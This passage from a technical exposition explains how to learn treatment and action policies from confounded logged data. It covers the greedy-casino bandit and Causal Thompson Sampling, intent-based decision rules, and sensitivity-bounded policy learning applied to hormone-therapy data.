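- There is a recorded side variable W, such as severity, that the action does not affect.
- The first source shares the target's reward mechanism, and the second shares its distribution of W given the recorded context.
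- The first source has instruments that are unrelated to the hidden confounders, given the recorded context.
- The instruments are informative enough to distinguish any two candidate reward functions, a condition called completeness.

Under these assumptions, the two sources identify the target's interventional value for each action and recorded context. In a second case, the action can affect W, which makes W a mediator, and identification also requires proxies for the hidden confounder. For sequential problems, the paper identifies the target's rewards and state transitions under further assumptions about how the state evolves.

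To allow for sampling error, the method keeps every model that fits the data reasonably well and chooses the policy whose worst-case value across those models is highest. In the bandit case with simple linear models, the policy's expected shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the size of the smallest dataset. This guarantee also requires the sources to cover the situations that the best target policy would encounter.

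The researchers ran numerical experiments on both estimating causal effects and learning target policies, and report that the results support the method. Such experiments can show that the estimator works when its assumptions hold, but not whether two real hospitals share the required mechanisms. The logs alone cannot show this either when the new hospital has no recorded outcomes.

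## A casino where the gambler's own inclination carries information

The rural clinic in the previous section could not detect a patient's strain, so the hidden confounder did not affect its choices. Sometimes, however, the hidden confounder also influences the agent that is about to act. A person who acts on a hunch may be reacting to something they could not name, and if that factor also affects the reward, the hunch carries information about it.

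Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, illustrate this with a greedy casino that has two slot machines. The casino has discovered that it can predict which machine a gambler will choose from whether the gambler is drunk and whether the lights are blinking. Half the gamblers are drunk and the lights blink half the time, independently, so the four combinations are equally common. The gamblers are unaware of the pattern. The machines have sensors that detect the combination, and they adjust the chance of winning to it.

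| Situation | Natural choice | Chance of winning on machine 1 | Chance of winning on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, lights off | Machine 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Sober, lights blinking | Machine 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Drunk, lights off | Machine 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Drunk, lights blinking | Machine 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

When gamblers choose freely, those on machine 1 are either sober with the lights off or drunk with the lights blinking, so they win (0.10 + 0.20)/2 = 15% of the time. The same calculation for machine 2 also gives 15%.

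The law requires a win rate of at least 30%. To check it, an inspector recruits gamblers and assigns them to machines at random. All four situations then occur equally often on each machine, so the win rate on machine 1 is (0.10 + 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.20)/4 = 30%, and the rate on machine 2 is the same. The casino passes the inspection, even though its ordinary customers win only 15% of the time, half the legal minimum.

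Both machines have an associational value of 0.15 and an interventional value of 0.30, so neither value favors one machine over the other. When Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl ran four standard bandit algorithms on the problem, the algorithms picked the better machine no more often than chance.

### Going against the inclination

Consider only the gamblers who are about to play machine 1. If they switched to machine 2, they would win (0.50 + 0.40)/2 = 45% of the time. The figures for all four combinations of intent and action are:

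| | Intends machine 1 | Intends machine 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plays machine 1 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Plays machine 2 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

A gambler who always plays the other machine therefore wins 45% of the time, compared with 30% for sticking to either machine. Even a gambler who knew about the sensors could not do better, because in every row of the payout table the better machine is the one the gambler was not going to choose. Knowing the gambler's intent is enough to tell which machine is better, even though it doesn't reveal whether the gambler is drunk or whether the lights are blinking.

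E[Y_a | I = i] is the average reward the agent would get if its action were set to a in the rounds where it intended i. Under the intent-based rule, an agent that has just formed the intent i chooses the action a with the highest E[Y_a | I = i]. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl call this rule the regret decision criterion.

They call this quantity the effect of treatment on the treated, a term that in statistics usually means the difference between two such averages. In the drug example from the first section, doctors treated 400 severe and 100 mild patients, and 58% of the 500 recovered. Without the drug, 160 of the severe and 80 of the mild patients would have recovered, or 48%. The effect of treatment on the treated, in this usual sense, is the difference of ten percentage points. The 48% is a counterfactual because it describes what would have happened to the patients who got the drug if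 they had not received it.

### What the log supplies and what needs an experiment

When the intended and the actual machine are the same, the log already has the answer. A gambler who intends to play machine 1 and is then told to play it has the same chance of winning as one who plays it unprompted. This principle, known as consistency, gives

E[Y_a | I = a] = E[Y|a]

and fills in the two 0.15 entries in the table. It lets the agent use other people's records only if their inclinations arose in the same way as its own.

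Every logged gambler played the machine they intended to play, so the log cannot supply the 0.45 entries. An experimenter can estimate them by randomising within each intent group, which means stopping each gambler just before the pull, recording the intended machine, and tossing a coin to decide which machine the gambler plays. The inspector also randomised but did not record intent, so his results average over the two groups.

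With only two machines, the inspector's average is still enough when combined with the log. Half of the gamblers intend to play machine 1, so its interventional value is

0.30 = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × m

where m is the average win rate on machine 1 among those who intended machine 2. This gives m = 0.45. The same split produced the causal bounds in the previous section, where there was no experiment to fix m. With three or more machines, m lumps together gamblers with different intents, and the equation gives only their average.

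### Causal Thompson Sampling

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl propose Causal Thompson Sampling, a version of Thompson sampling that keeps a separate distribution for each combination of intent and arm, or four distributions in the casino.

1. Before the first round, enter the log's averages for the two combinations in which intent and action agree.
2. At the start of each round, read the agent's intent.
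3. For that intent, look up the current estimates for the intended machine and the other machine.
4. Subtract the absolute difference between the estimates from 1. Give the result as a weight to the machine with the lower estimate, and give the other machine a weight of 1.
5. Draw a win rate from each machine's distribution for that intent, multiply it by the machine's weight, and play the machine with the higher product.
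6. Add the win or loss to the distribution for that intent and machine.

Once the estimates are accurate, the difference in the greedy casino is 0.30, so the algorithm multiplies every draw for the intended machine by 0.70. The weights make the algorithm commit sooner to the machine that is ahead, but they could also make it choose a better machine less often if that machine had an unlucky start. The paper supports the weights with simulations and does not give a proof.

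### How much comes from intent and how much from the log

The researchers simulated three algorithms over 1,000 trials and averaged the results over 1,000 repetitions. The first is ordinary Thompson sampling, which ignores intent. The second uses intent as a context and keeps a separate distribution for each combination of intent and machine, but starts without the log. The third is Causal Thompson Sampling. The researchers measured regret against an ideal player who can see both the drunkenness and the lights.

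Besides the greedy casino, they tested an example called "paradoxical switching", in which gamblers choose machines as before but the payouts are different.

| Situation | Natural choice | Chance of winning on machine 1 | Chance of winning on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, lights off | Machine 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Sober, lights blinking | Machine 2 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Drunk, lights off | Machine 2 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
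| Drunk, lights blinking | Machine 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

In the log, machine 1 looks far better, with a win rate of 40% against 15% for machine 2. In a randomised experiment, machine 2 is slightly better, at 37.5% against 35%. But each gambler's better choice is the machine they don't intend to play. Gamblers who intend to play machine 1 win 60% of the time if they switch and 40% if they don't. Those who intend to play machine 2 win 30% if they switch and 15% if they don't. Switching every time therefore wins 45% overall.

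The mean regrets were:

| | Greedy casino | Paradoxical switching |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling, ignoring intent | 150.47 | 83.56 |
| Thompson sampling, intent as context | 11.03 | 13.39 |
| Causal Thompson Sampling | 0.94 | 4.71 |

The top row follows from the payout tables. In the greedy casino, ignoring intent loses 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15 per trial, or 150 over 1,000 trials. In paradoxical switching, the loss per trial is 0.075 on machine 2 and 0.10 on machine 1, so the total over 1,000 trials must be between 75 and 100.

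Using intent as a context removed about 139 of the 150 points of regret in the greedy casino, and about 70 of the 84 in paradoxical switching. Causal Thompson Sampling removed another 10 points in the greedy casino and 9 in paradoxical switching. Some of this further gain may come from the weights in step 4, which the causal version also adds, rather than from the log.

An agent that ignores intent loses 0.15 per trial in the greedy casino for as long as it plays, so the advantage of using intent keeps growing. The advantage of using the log levels off, because the log mostly saves the agent some early exploration.

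### When intent helps

In both examples, a good rule is to do the opposite of what you intended. A referee for NIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, pointed out that an ordinary bandit algorithm could learn this rule if its two arms were "follow the inclination" and "go against it". That approach works in both examples, but it would fail where one intent is a good guide and another is a bad one.

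An inclination can also be right, as the specialist's was in the first strain model from the previous section. *Structural Causal Bandits* (Lee and Bareinboim, 2018) gives a more extreme example, in which a hidden coin determines both what the system does when left alone and which action earns the reward. The system earns the full reward every time when left alone, but only half the time when its action is fixed in advance.

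Intent may not be useful even when confounding is strong. In the drug example, the doctors' inclinations depend heavily on severity, but the drug is better both for the patients they intend to treat and for the others. The intent-based rule is therefore to treat everyone, the same rule we would choose from an ordinary randomised trial.

In their 2026 introduction, Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the best intent-based policy is never worse than the best fixed arm, since it can ignore the intent. Without hidden confounding, the two are equally good. In the worst case, an algorithm that ignores intent earns on average at least 0.5 less per round than the best intent-based policy, however long it plays. This would happen, for example, in a casino that always paid gamblers who went against their inclination and never paid those who followed it.

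But learning the intent-based policy takes more data because each intent needs its own estimates. The 2026 introduction includes an algorithm that runs a separate upper-confidence-bound learner for each intent. With K arms and T rounds, its regret is at most a constant times K√(T log T). The same argument for a single learner gives a bound proportional to √(K T log T), which is smaller by a factor of √K. So with ten arms, an agent whose intent carries no information would have a regret bound about three times larger than if it had ignored intent.

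### Is it just a contextual bandit?

In the published NIPS reviews of *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, another referee objected that if the intent can be measured before the pull, the problem is "just" a contextual bandit with intent as the context. The referee also asked why the middle algorithm in the simulations did not use the logged data, since with that data it should do at least as well as the causal algorithm.

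In their reply, Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl agreed that contextual bandit algorithms can solve the problem by treating intent as a context, and called this the essence of their proposal. They claimed credit for distinguishing intended from executed actions, and for showing how the distinction lets a bandit algorithm use observational data. In a footnote in the paper, they wrote that predilection "does not uniquely map to the contextual bandit problem", because not every variable is suitable for controlling confounding, and identifying the suitable ones requires knowing how the data arose.

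The 2026 introduction also distinguishes an intent from an ordinary context. A context such as a patient's age is the same whoever chooses the action, whereas an intent is the action the agent will take unless something overrides it. The introduction adds that standard online algorithms discard the intent, so an agent has to interrupt itself to obtain an intent it can use as a context.

The referee is right about the algorithm. The middle version is a contextual bandit, and it produced about 90% of the total improvement in both simulations. The footnote's warning also matters little for an agent that runs its own experiments, because any variable it observes before acting can be used as context.

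The causal argument adds more when the agent learns from a log. The casino log has no column for intent, so a contextual bandit algorithm would appear to lack its context. But the logged gamblers did what they intended, so consistency implies that the action column also records intent. The inspector's data can't be used this way because his coin broke the link between intent and action. Once the action column is known to record intent, the contextual algorithm can start from the log too, so the comparison between the lower two rows of the results was not quite fair.

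### Reading an intent before it becomes an action

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl do not think that assuming an agent knows its intent is a strong assumption. In their reply to the referees, they suggest interrupting any reasoning agent just before it acts and treating the choice it was about to make as its intent.

*Sequential Counterfactual Decision-Making Under Confounded Reward* (Skalnes, 2022) gives an example with two separate decision-makers. A driver turns the wheel left or right, and a computer in the wheel senses the choice and decides which way the car goes. Road conditions affect both the driver's choice and the risk of a crash. The computer can learn when to overrule the driver if it senses the choice accurately and the road conditions don't change before it acts.

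Skalnes also states that observing the driver's intent adds nothing if the causal graph implies that the intent is statistically independent of the reward under the policy. The converse does not hold, because the intent can be related to the reward without changing which action is best, as in the drug example.

A person's intent is harder to identify when they deliberate. A gambler might lean towards machine 1, reconsider, and settle on machine 2. According to the 2026 introduction, only the final choice counts as the intent. This definition works if the gambler doesn't know the rule. A gambler who has learned that his hunches lose may start to second-guess them, and the stored averages may then not describe his new inclinations.

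Measuring the value of going against an intent also requires someone to overrule it at least some of the time. Della Penna, Reid and Balduzzi (2016) object in *Compliance-Aware Bandits* that overruling a patient or a doctor is often impossible or unethical, so the necessary data may not exist. They propose an algorithm that recommends a treatment and then observes which treatment the patient takes. This only partly reveals the patient's inclination, because a patient who takes a recommended drug might have taken it anyway.

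Crediting each result to the treatment the patient took can bring the confounding back. Della Penna and colleagues give an example in which rich and healthy patients always take a treatment, while poorer and less healthy patients take it only when a doctor prescribes it. The treatment lowers everyone's wellbeing by 0.25, but it looks beneficial if enough of the patients are rich. They therefore combine three learners. One credits each result to the treatment recommended, another credits it to the treatment taken, and the third learns only from cases in which the two agree. A fourth learner learns which of the three to use.

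In simulations based on data from a large stroke trial, this combination produced 9.2 more survivors than random assignment, compared with 7.9 more for the best method that ignored compliance. The improvement is modest, but the method never has to force a treatment on anyone.

### More than two machines

The referees also doubted that the method would work with more than two arms. Forney, Pearl and Bareinboim (2017), in *Counterfactual Data-Fusion for Online Reinforcement Learners*, answer with a proof that randomising within intent groups works for any number of actions, and with a casino that has four machines. All four intents are equally common, and the chances of winning are:

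| | Intends 1 | Intends 2 | Intends 3 | Intends 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Plays 2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Plays 3 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Plays 4 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Gamblers who choose freely win 20% of the time, and those whom an inspector assigns to machines at random win 40%. The best rule is to play the machine after the intended one (or machine 1 for those who intended machine 4), which wins 60% of the time. Avoiding the intended machine and choosing among the others at random would win about 47%.

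The log fills in the four entries on the diagonal. The inspector's experiment adds one equation per machine, but each equation has three unknown entries, so the agent has to learn some of them by playing. Forney and colleagues combine three estimates of each unknown entry:

- **The agent's own results** for that intent and machine.
- **Results for the same machine under other intents.** Machine 2's experimental average is 0.40. If the agent already knows that it pays 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50 under intents 2, 3 and 4, then 0.40 = 0.25 × (m + 0.20 + 0.30 + 0.50), and the missing entry m for intent 1 is 0.60.
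- **Results for other machines under the same intent.** This uses the equations for two machines together, dividing one by the other to eliminate the frequency of the intent.

The algorithm averages the three estimates, giving less weight to the noisier ones. The estimate from other machines probably contributes least because, algebraically, the second machine's data only give another way to calculate how common the intent is, which can already be estimated directly from a large log.

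In simulations with 3,000 rounds and 1,000 repetitions, the combined method had a mean regret of 42.23 in the four-machine casino, compared with 65.04 for an intent-based algorithm that used the log but not the experiment. In a four-machine version of paradoxical switching, the corresponding regrets were 36.91 and 64.70. An ordinary experiment is therefore still useful even if it did not record intent, although both comparisons assume large samples from the same casino.

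### More than one decision

The 2026 introduction extends the approach to Markov decision processes in which a new, independent confounder affects each step. The action value gets the intent i as an extra argument and becomes Q(s,i,a), the expected total reward from taking action a in state s after intending i. For the best policy, it satisfies

Q(s,i,a) = E[ R + γ max_a′ Q(s′,i′,a′) | s, i, a ]

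where i′ is the intent that the agent will form in the next state s′. This is the usual Bellman equation with the intent added to the state, so standard algorithms can solve it.

In the introduction's example, a store manager decides in each period whether to reorder stock. Following the manager's plan earns an average of 0.1 per period, and doing the opposite earns 0.9. In a simulation with ten decisions per episode, regret grew in proportion to the number of episodes for a learner that ignored the manager's plan, and more slowly for a learner that used it.

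Overruling one decision can also change later intents. Skalnes imagines a computer that controls both the turn signal and the wheel. If it changes the signal, the driver may then want to turn the wheel differently, so the two recorded intents may differ from those the driver would have had without interference. Skalnes shows how to estimate the rewards of such a policy, but leaves open how to recover what would have happened to drivers who would have had a given pair of intents without interference.

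All of these policies need a person whose inclination still responds to the hidden confounder. If the store replaces its manager with a program that uses only the recorded stock level, it loses the information in the manager's plan. Bareinboim and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between autonomy and optimality, and let the designer limit how often the system consults a person. A self-driving car might ask for the driver's input during at most 10% of the driving time. Their planning algorithm then searches for the policy with the highest reward within that limit.

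## Hormone therapy: choosing a policy when the hidden bias is assumed to be limited

Causal bounds from a log alone allow for a hidden confounder of any strength, so they never rule out an action. But people often believe that unrecorded factors influenced the treatment decisions only somewhat. Kallus and Zhou turn this belief into a method for choosing policies. They test it on hormone therapy for menopause, where a large trial contradicted years of observational research.

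Hormone therapy relieves hot flushes and other symptoms. US prescriptions rose from 13.6 million to 31.7 million between 1982 and 1992, partly because observational studies suggested that it also protected the heart. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand*, a review, cites a 1998 meta-analysis in which women on combined oestrogen and progestin had 0.66 times the usual risk of coronary heart disease.

The Women's Health Initiative, a US research programme for women aged 50 to 79, ran a trial and an observational study side by side. In the trial, 16,608 women received either the combined hormones or a placebo at random. The investigators stopped it early because the health risks exceeded the benefits. Women on hormones developed coronary heart disease at a 29% higher rate than women on the placebo (hazard ratio 1.29, 95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.63). Earlier observational research had suggested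 that hormones lowered the rate by 40% to 50%.

Hidden confounding is an obvious possible explanation. Women who chose hormones may have exercised more and eaten better, and their records would not show it. Kallus and Zhou also mention that doctors may have prescribed hormones to women whose symptoms were already worse, which would create a bias in the other direction.

### How much of the gap was hidden confounding

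The trial and the observational studies differed in more than randomisation. In *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008) therefore imitated the trial's design and analysis using data from the Nurses' Health Study, one of the observational studies that had suggested a benefit. They traced part of the disagreement to how researchers had analysed the observational data.

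The timing of the comparison was a large part of the problem. In the trials, hormones raised the risk of a heart attack in the first years of use, and the risk fell later. As *Point: Incident Exposures, Prevalent Exposures, and Causal Inference* (2015) explains, the observational studies started with women who were already taking hormones. Most of these women were past the dangerous period. If a drug causes 20 heart attacks per thousand women in the first year of use and prevents two per thousand in each later year, a study that enrols women in their fifth year on the drug will find only the benefit.

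Prentice, Langer and colleagues (2005), in *Combined postmenopausal hormone therapy and cardiovascular disease*, compared the Women's Health Initiative's trial with its observational study of 53,054 women. *Comparing the Observational and Clinical Trial Arms of the Women's Health Initiative*, a newsletter summary of their work, reports that after adjustment for age, relative risks were 39% to 48% lower in the observational study than in the trial. Once the researchers also adjusted for the time since each woman had started therapy, the two studies agreed fairly closely. They attributed the gap to both ordinary confounding and differences in time since starting therapy.

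So the famous discrepancy overstates the hidden confounding. The method below assumes a limit only on how far hidden factors influenced the choice of treatment, so it does not protect against a log that leaves out the first years of use.

### Limiting the odds

Kallus and Zhou use the marginal sensitivity model, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan introduced. It compares the nominal propensity ẽ, estimated from the recorded features, with the true propensity e. The comparison uses odds, where a probability p has odds of p/(1 − p). The model assumes that

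1/Γ ≤ [e/(1 − e)] / [ẽ/(1 − ẽ)] ≤ Γ

With Γ = 1, the two propensities are equal and there is no hidden confounding. With Γ = 2, hidden factors can at most double or halve the odds that a patient received the treatment they did.

Inverse propensity weighting needs the true weight W = 1/e, but the log supplies only the nominal weight W̃ = 1/ẽ. The limit on the odds gives a range for W in three steps:

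1. Write the weight as W = 1 + (1 − e)/e. The second term is 1 divided by the true odds.
2. In the same way, W̃ − 1 is 1 divided by the nominal odds.
3. The true odds are between 1/Γ and Γ times the nominal odds, so W − 1 is between (W̃ − 1)/Γ and Γ(W̃ − 1).

The range is therefore

1 + (W̃ − 1)/Γ ≤ W ≤ 1 + Γ(W̃ − 1)

A patient with a nominal propensity of 0.5 has a nominal weight of 2. With Γ = 2, the true weight is between 1.5 and 3, which corresponds to a true propensity between one third and two thirds. For a nominal propensity of 0.2, the true weight is between 3 and 9, and for 0.8 it is between 1.125 and 1.5. Hidden confounding can therefore change the weights most for patients whose treatment decisions were unusual.

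In the drug example where severity was missing from the log, every patient had a nominal propensity of 0.5, or odds of 1. But doctors treated 70% of the patients who would not recover on the drug, so the odds of treatment for those patients were 2.33. The model describes that log correctly only if Γ is at least 2.33.

### Improving on a baseline in the worst case

Because the true weights are uncertain, the value of every policy is uncertain too. Kallus and Zhou choose the policy with the best worst-case improvement over a baseline, such as current treatment guidelines or no treatment. The analyst picks Γ and a class of policies to search. The method then evaluates each policy using the weights within the allowed ranges that minimize its estimated improvement over the baseline.

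The method divides the weights in each treatment group by their total before averaging, so a hidden factor that raised every weight in a group by the same proportion would not affect the choice of policy.

Suppose the guideline in the drug example is to treat everyone, and a hospital is considering dropping the drug because untreated patients in the log recovered more often. The weights least favourable to this change are lowest for untreated patients who recovered and highest for untreated patients who did not. The reverse is true for treated patients.

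| Γ | Lowest recovery rate without the drug | Highest recovery rate with the drug | Worst-case gain from dropping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.58 | +0.14 |
| 1.2 | 0.68 | 0.62 | +0.06 |
| 1.5 | 0.63 | 0.67 | −0.04 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.73 | −0.17 |

Dropping the drug actually causes a loss of 0.10. An analyst who sets Γ above about 1.36 keeps the guideline and avoids that loss, even though the true confounding is much stronger than 1.36.

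If the guideline had been to treat no one, the method would have kept that too, at every value of Γ. The drug already looks worse than no drug at Γ = 1, and a larger Γ can only lower its worst case. Patients would miss a treatment that adds ten percentage points to their chance of recovery. The method protects against harmful changes from the baseline, so its recommendation depends on the baseline chosen.

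### Finding the worst weights

The weights of thousands of patients can be combined in infinitely many ways, but only a few combinations can be the worst. For example, three treated patients spent 1, 2 and 4 days in hospital, and each has a weight between 1.5 and 3. The candidate policy would treat all three and the baseline would treat none, so the policy's worst case is the combination that gives the highest weighted average stay.

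Raising a patient's weight increases the average if their stay is longer than the current average, and decreases it otherwise. In the worst case, therefore, patients above some cutoff have the highest allowed weight and those below it have the lowest. Sorting the patients by length of stay leaves only a few cutoffs to try:

- All three at 3: the average is 2.33 days.
- The shortest stay at 1.5 and the others at 3: 2.60 days.
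- The two shorter stays at 1.5 and the longest at 3: 2.75 days.
- All three at 1.5: 2.33 days again.

The worst case is 2.75 days. Kallus and Zhou prove that this method works in general when each outcome is multiplied by the difference between the probabilities that the candidate and the baseline would choose the logged treatment. The average rises to a peak and then falls as the cutoff moves up, so the search can stop at the first drop.

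The method alternates between computing the worst weights for the current policy and adjusting the policy slightly to do better under those weights. Because this search can get stuck at a policy that small changes cannot improve, the method restarts it from several random policies and keeps the best result. If no policy improves on the baseline in the worst case, the method keeps the baseline.

### What the safety guarantee covers

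Kallus and Zhou prove that, with high probability,

true improvement ≥ estimated worst-case improvement − C/√n

where n is the number of logged cases and C is a constant that does not depend on n. If the baseline is one of the policies in the search, the first term on the right is never negative, because the method can always choose the baseline itself. The learned policy is then no worse than the baseline, apart from a sampling error that shrinks as the log grows. A clearly positive worst-case estimate is evidence of a real gain.

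The guarantee has four conditions:

- Γ is large enough for the true weights to lie in their assumed ranges.
- Outcomes have a known limit on their size.
- Every treatment has at least some minimum true probability for every patient. A smaller minimum makes C larger.
- The class of policies is not too flexible. Logistic rules and decision trees of limited depth both qualify.

Estimating the nominal propensities adds another error, which also shrinks with more data.

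The baseline must be a rule based on recorded features, and current care often doesn't follow such a rule. The specialist in the first strain model, for example, relied on an unrecorded test and cured more patients than either drug would have if given to everyone. A policy guaranteed to do at least as well as "drug 1 for everyone" could still be worse than the specialist it replaces.

As Γ grows, the method increasingly falls back on the baseline. A larger Γ keeps all the weights that a smaller one allowed and adds more extreme ones, so any other policy's worst-case improvement over the baseline cannot rise. Eventually no other policy has a worst-case improvement above zero, which is the baseline's improvement over itself under any weights.

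### Tests on simulated patients and on the hormone data

The first experiment used simulated patients with five recorded features. The hidden confounder was whether the patient would do better with the treatment than without it, and the researchers set its influence to the limit allowed by Γ = 1.5. They ran the experiment 50 times, generating 200 patients each time, and used "treat no one" as the baseline.

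Two standard methods that assume no hidden confounding did worse than the robust policies. One used ordinary inverse propensity weights, and the other used a causal forest, which estimates how a treatment's effect varies with the recorded features. The researchers also tested a less cautious version of their method, which limits the total change in the weights as well as each individual change. It suits cases where hidden factors influenced only some of the treatment decisions. The researchers generated the simulation's confounding from the same model their method assumes, so the results show that the method works when that model is true.

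The hormone therapy experiment is more realistic, though still partly simulated. Kallus and Zhou trained policies on 48,458 women from the observational study and evaluated them on 13,594 women from the trial. The features, the treatment decisions and the blood pressure readings were real. The outcome, for which lower is better, was

Y = systolic blood pressure + λ × treatment

where λ is an invented bonus between −0.5 and −1.5 for each treated woman, standing in for the therapy's other benefits. Coronary heart disease, the outcome behind the original controversy, was not part of the test.

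The table gives some of the results as the change in average outcome compared with treating no one. Negative numbers are improvements. The table lists Γ, while the paper lists log Γ.

| Γ | λ = −0.57 | λ = −0.79 | λ = −0.93 | λ = −1.43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | +0.59 | +0.86 | +0.24 | −0.18 |
| 1.13 | 0.00 | −0.23 | +0.08 | −0.22 |
| 1.20 | 0.00 | −0.51 | −0.47 | +0.21 |
| 1.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.02 | +0.51 |
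| 7.39 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the first three columns, a policy that assumes almost no hidden confounding (Γ = 1.05) does harm. With λ = −0.79 or −0.93, somewhat larger values of Γ produce policies that do good instead, and very large values produce policies that treat no one. For moderate bonuses like these, the policies tended to treat younger women, which fits current medical opinion that the therapy is riskier for older women.

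In the last column, where the invented benefit is large, treating most women is a good policy and ordinary inverse propensity weighting does well. But the robust policy at Γ = 1.28 does 0.51 worse than treating no one, which is the outcome the method is supposed to prevent. Γ may have been too small for the true confounding. The trial participants were also a different population from the women in the log, and the guarantee applies only to the log's population.

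Chance could also explain much of the table, which has no standard errors. The evaluation doubles each woman's outcome and does not normalise the weights. If blood pressure was in its usual units, with an average near 130, the estimate for a policy that treats half of the women has a standard error of about 1.6, which is larger than any gain or loss in the table. The experiment illustrates how the method behaves as Γ changes, but it is weak evidence that the gains are real.

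### Choosing Γ without knowing the confounder

Only the trial reveals which values of Γ worked well. An analyst with nothing but a log has to choose Γ some other way, and Kallus and Zhou suggest using the recorded features as a guide:

1. Estimate the propensities with all the recorded features.
2. Remove one feature, such as age, and estimate them again.
3. For each patient, calculate how much the odds of treatment changed.
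4. Repeat for every feature, then ask whether a missing variable could plausibly matter as much as the recorded ones.

In the hormone data, removing a feature usually changed the odds by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2, but removing age or one of a few others had a larger effect. Kallus and Zhou conclude that an analyst who doubts that any missing variable is as informative as age should guard against values of Γ up to about 1.2.

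They then train a policy for each of several values of Γ and plot each policy's worst case under other values. The policy trained with Γ = 1.05 could do considerable harm if the true value was between 1.1 and 1.2. The policy trained with Γ = 1.14 stayed safe up to 1.2 and lost little benefit if the confounding was weaker. In the trial evaluation, however, the policy for Γ = 1.15 improved the outcome by 0.21 with λ = −0.93 and worsened it by 0.48 with λ = −1.21.

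The log is not enough to confirm any of these choices. In the drug example, the same log could have come from doctors who tossed a coin to decide who got the drug, if the drug really does lower the recovery rate. Γ = 1 would then be correct.

Comparing a hidden cause with recorded features is only an analogy, and it can fail badly. It would have done so in some of the Facebook campaigns that Gordon and colleagues studied, where a missing variable had to outweigh all the recorded ones. Hospitals may also fail to record severity because it is hard to reduce to a number, even though doctors rely on it heavily.

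### Tighter bounds from the same assumption

In *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025) keep the marginal sensitivity model but improve the calculation. They criticise the earlier method because its bounds are not sharp, meaning that tighter bounds would still be valid under the same assumption.

The drug example shows where the slack comes from. At Γ = 2, the weights most favourable to the drug are 3 for the 290 treated patients who recovered and 1.5 for the 210 who did not. These weights add up to 870 + 315 = 1,185, although the treated patients are supposed to represent 1,000 people. Kallus and Zhou divide by this total, which gives a recovery rate of 870 / 1,185 = 73.4%. If the weights must instead add up to 1,000, the 210 who did not recover still represent at least 315 people, which leaves at most 685 recoveries, or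 68.5%.

The difference grows with Γ. As Γ becomes very large, the sharp bounds on treating everyone approach 0.29 and 0.79, which are the causal bounds from the log alone. The older bounds approach 0 and 1, so they become wider than the bounds obtained with no assumption about the strength of confounding.

Hess and colleagues show that the worst case for a policy can be built from separate worst cases for each action and set of features. If a higher outcome is worse and Q⁺(a,x) is the highest average outcome the model allows for action a in patients with features x, the worst-case value is

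V⁺(π) = E[ Σ_a π(a|x) Q⁺(a,x) ]

A formula for this quantity replaces the search for the worst weights, so the method only has to minimise over policies. This avoids alternating between weights and policies, which can be unstable, particularly when small propensities produce very large weights. The new estimator also corrects for errors in the fitted models and has the lowest possible variance among unbiased estimators, a property called semiparametric efficiency. In experiments with synthetic and real data, it outperformed existing methods and simpler versions of itself.

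Sharper bounds make the method less cautious at any given Γ, so the choice of Γ matters more. In the drug example, an analyst using the older bounds would mistakenly drop the drug for values of Γ up to about 1.36, while one using the sharp bounds would do so up to 1.5.

### Correcting the log with a small trial

Someone who also has a small trial can measure part of the bias. A trial large enough to establish the drug's true recovery rate of 70% would show that Γ = 2 is too low, because the sharp upper bound at that value is 68.5%. *Removing Hidden Confounding by Experimental Grounding* (Kallus, Puli and Shalit, 2018) uses the trial to correct the log's estimates.

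For a single overall effect, correcting the log's estimate only reproduces the trial's result. The drug's estimated effect on the recovery rate is −0.14 in the log and +0.10 in the trial, so the bias correction is +0.24, and adding it to −0.14 gives +0.10 again. The log becomes useful when the effect varies between patients and the trial is too small, or enrolled too narrow a range of patients, to show how.

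Let τ(x) be the true effect for patients with features x, and ω(x) the difference between treated and untreated patients in the log. The method works as follows:

1. Estimate ω(x) from the log with any suitable machine learning method.
2. For each trial participant, multiply the outcome by 2 if they received the treatment and by −2 if they did not. With a fair coin deciding who was treated, this is a very noisy but unbiased estimate of τ(x).
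3. Subtract the log's estimate ω(x) from this number.
4. Fit a linear function of x to the differences. This is the estimated correction.
5. Add the correction to ω(x) for every patient in the target population, including those unlike anyone in the trial.

The correction has to be simple, but the effect can be a complicated function because the log has enough data to learn its shape. Kallus and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true effects if the correction is linear, the log covers the kinds of people in the trial, and taking part in the trial doesn't change how people respond. Assuming a linear correction is weaker than assuming no hidden confounding, which amounts to assuming that the correction is zero everywhere.

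The assumption is still strong where the trial has no participants. In the researchers' simulation, the trial covers a single feature x from −1 to 1, while the log extends from about −3 to 3. The true effect is 0.75x² + 2x + 1, and the log adds a bias of x. At x = −3, the effect estimated from the log is therefore −1.25, when the true effect is 1.75. The method recovered the effect reasonably well over the whole range, but the simulated bias was exactly linear. If the bias were x³, the best straight line over the trial's range would be 0.6x, so at x = 3 the correction would remove only 1.8 of a bias of 27.

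The second test used Tennessee's STAR experiment, which began in 1985 and randomly assigned pupils to small or regular classes. The data included 4,218 first-grade pupils and their combined scores in listening, reading and mathematics. The researchers treated a random 10% to 50% of the rural and inner-city pupils as the small trial. To create a confounded log from the remaining pupils, they included every pupil from the regular classes but only the lower-scoring half of those from the small classes. They also added urban and suburban pupils, selected in the same way, and deleted the column recording the type of area.

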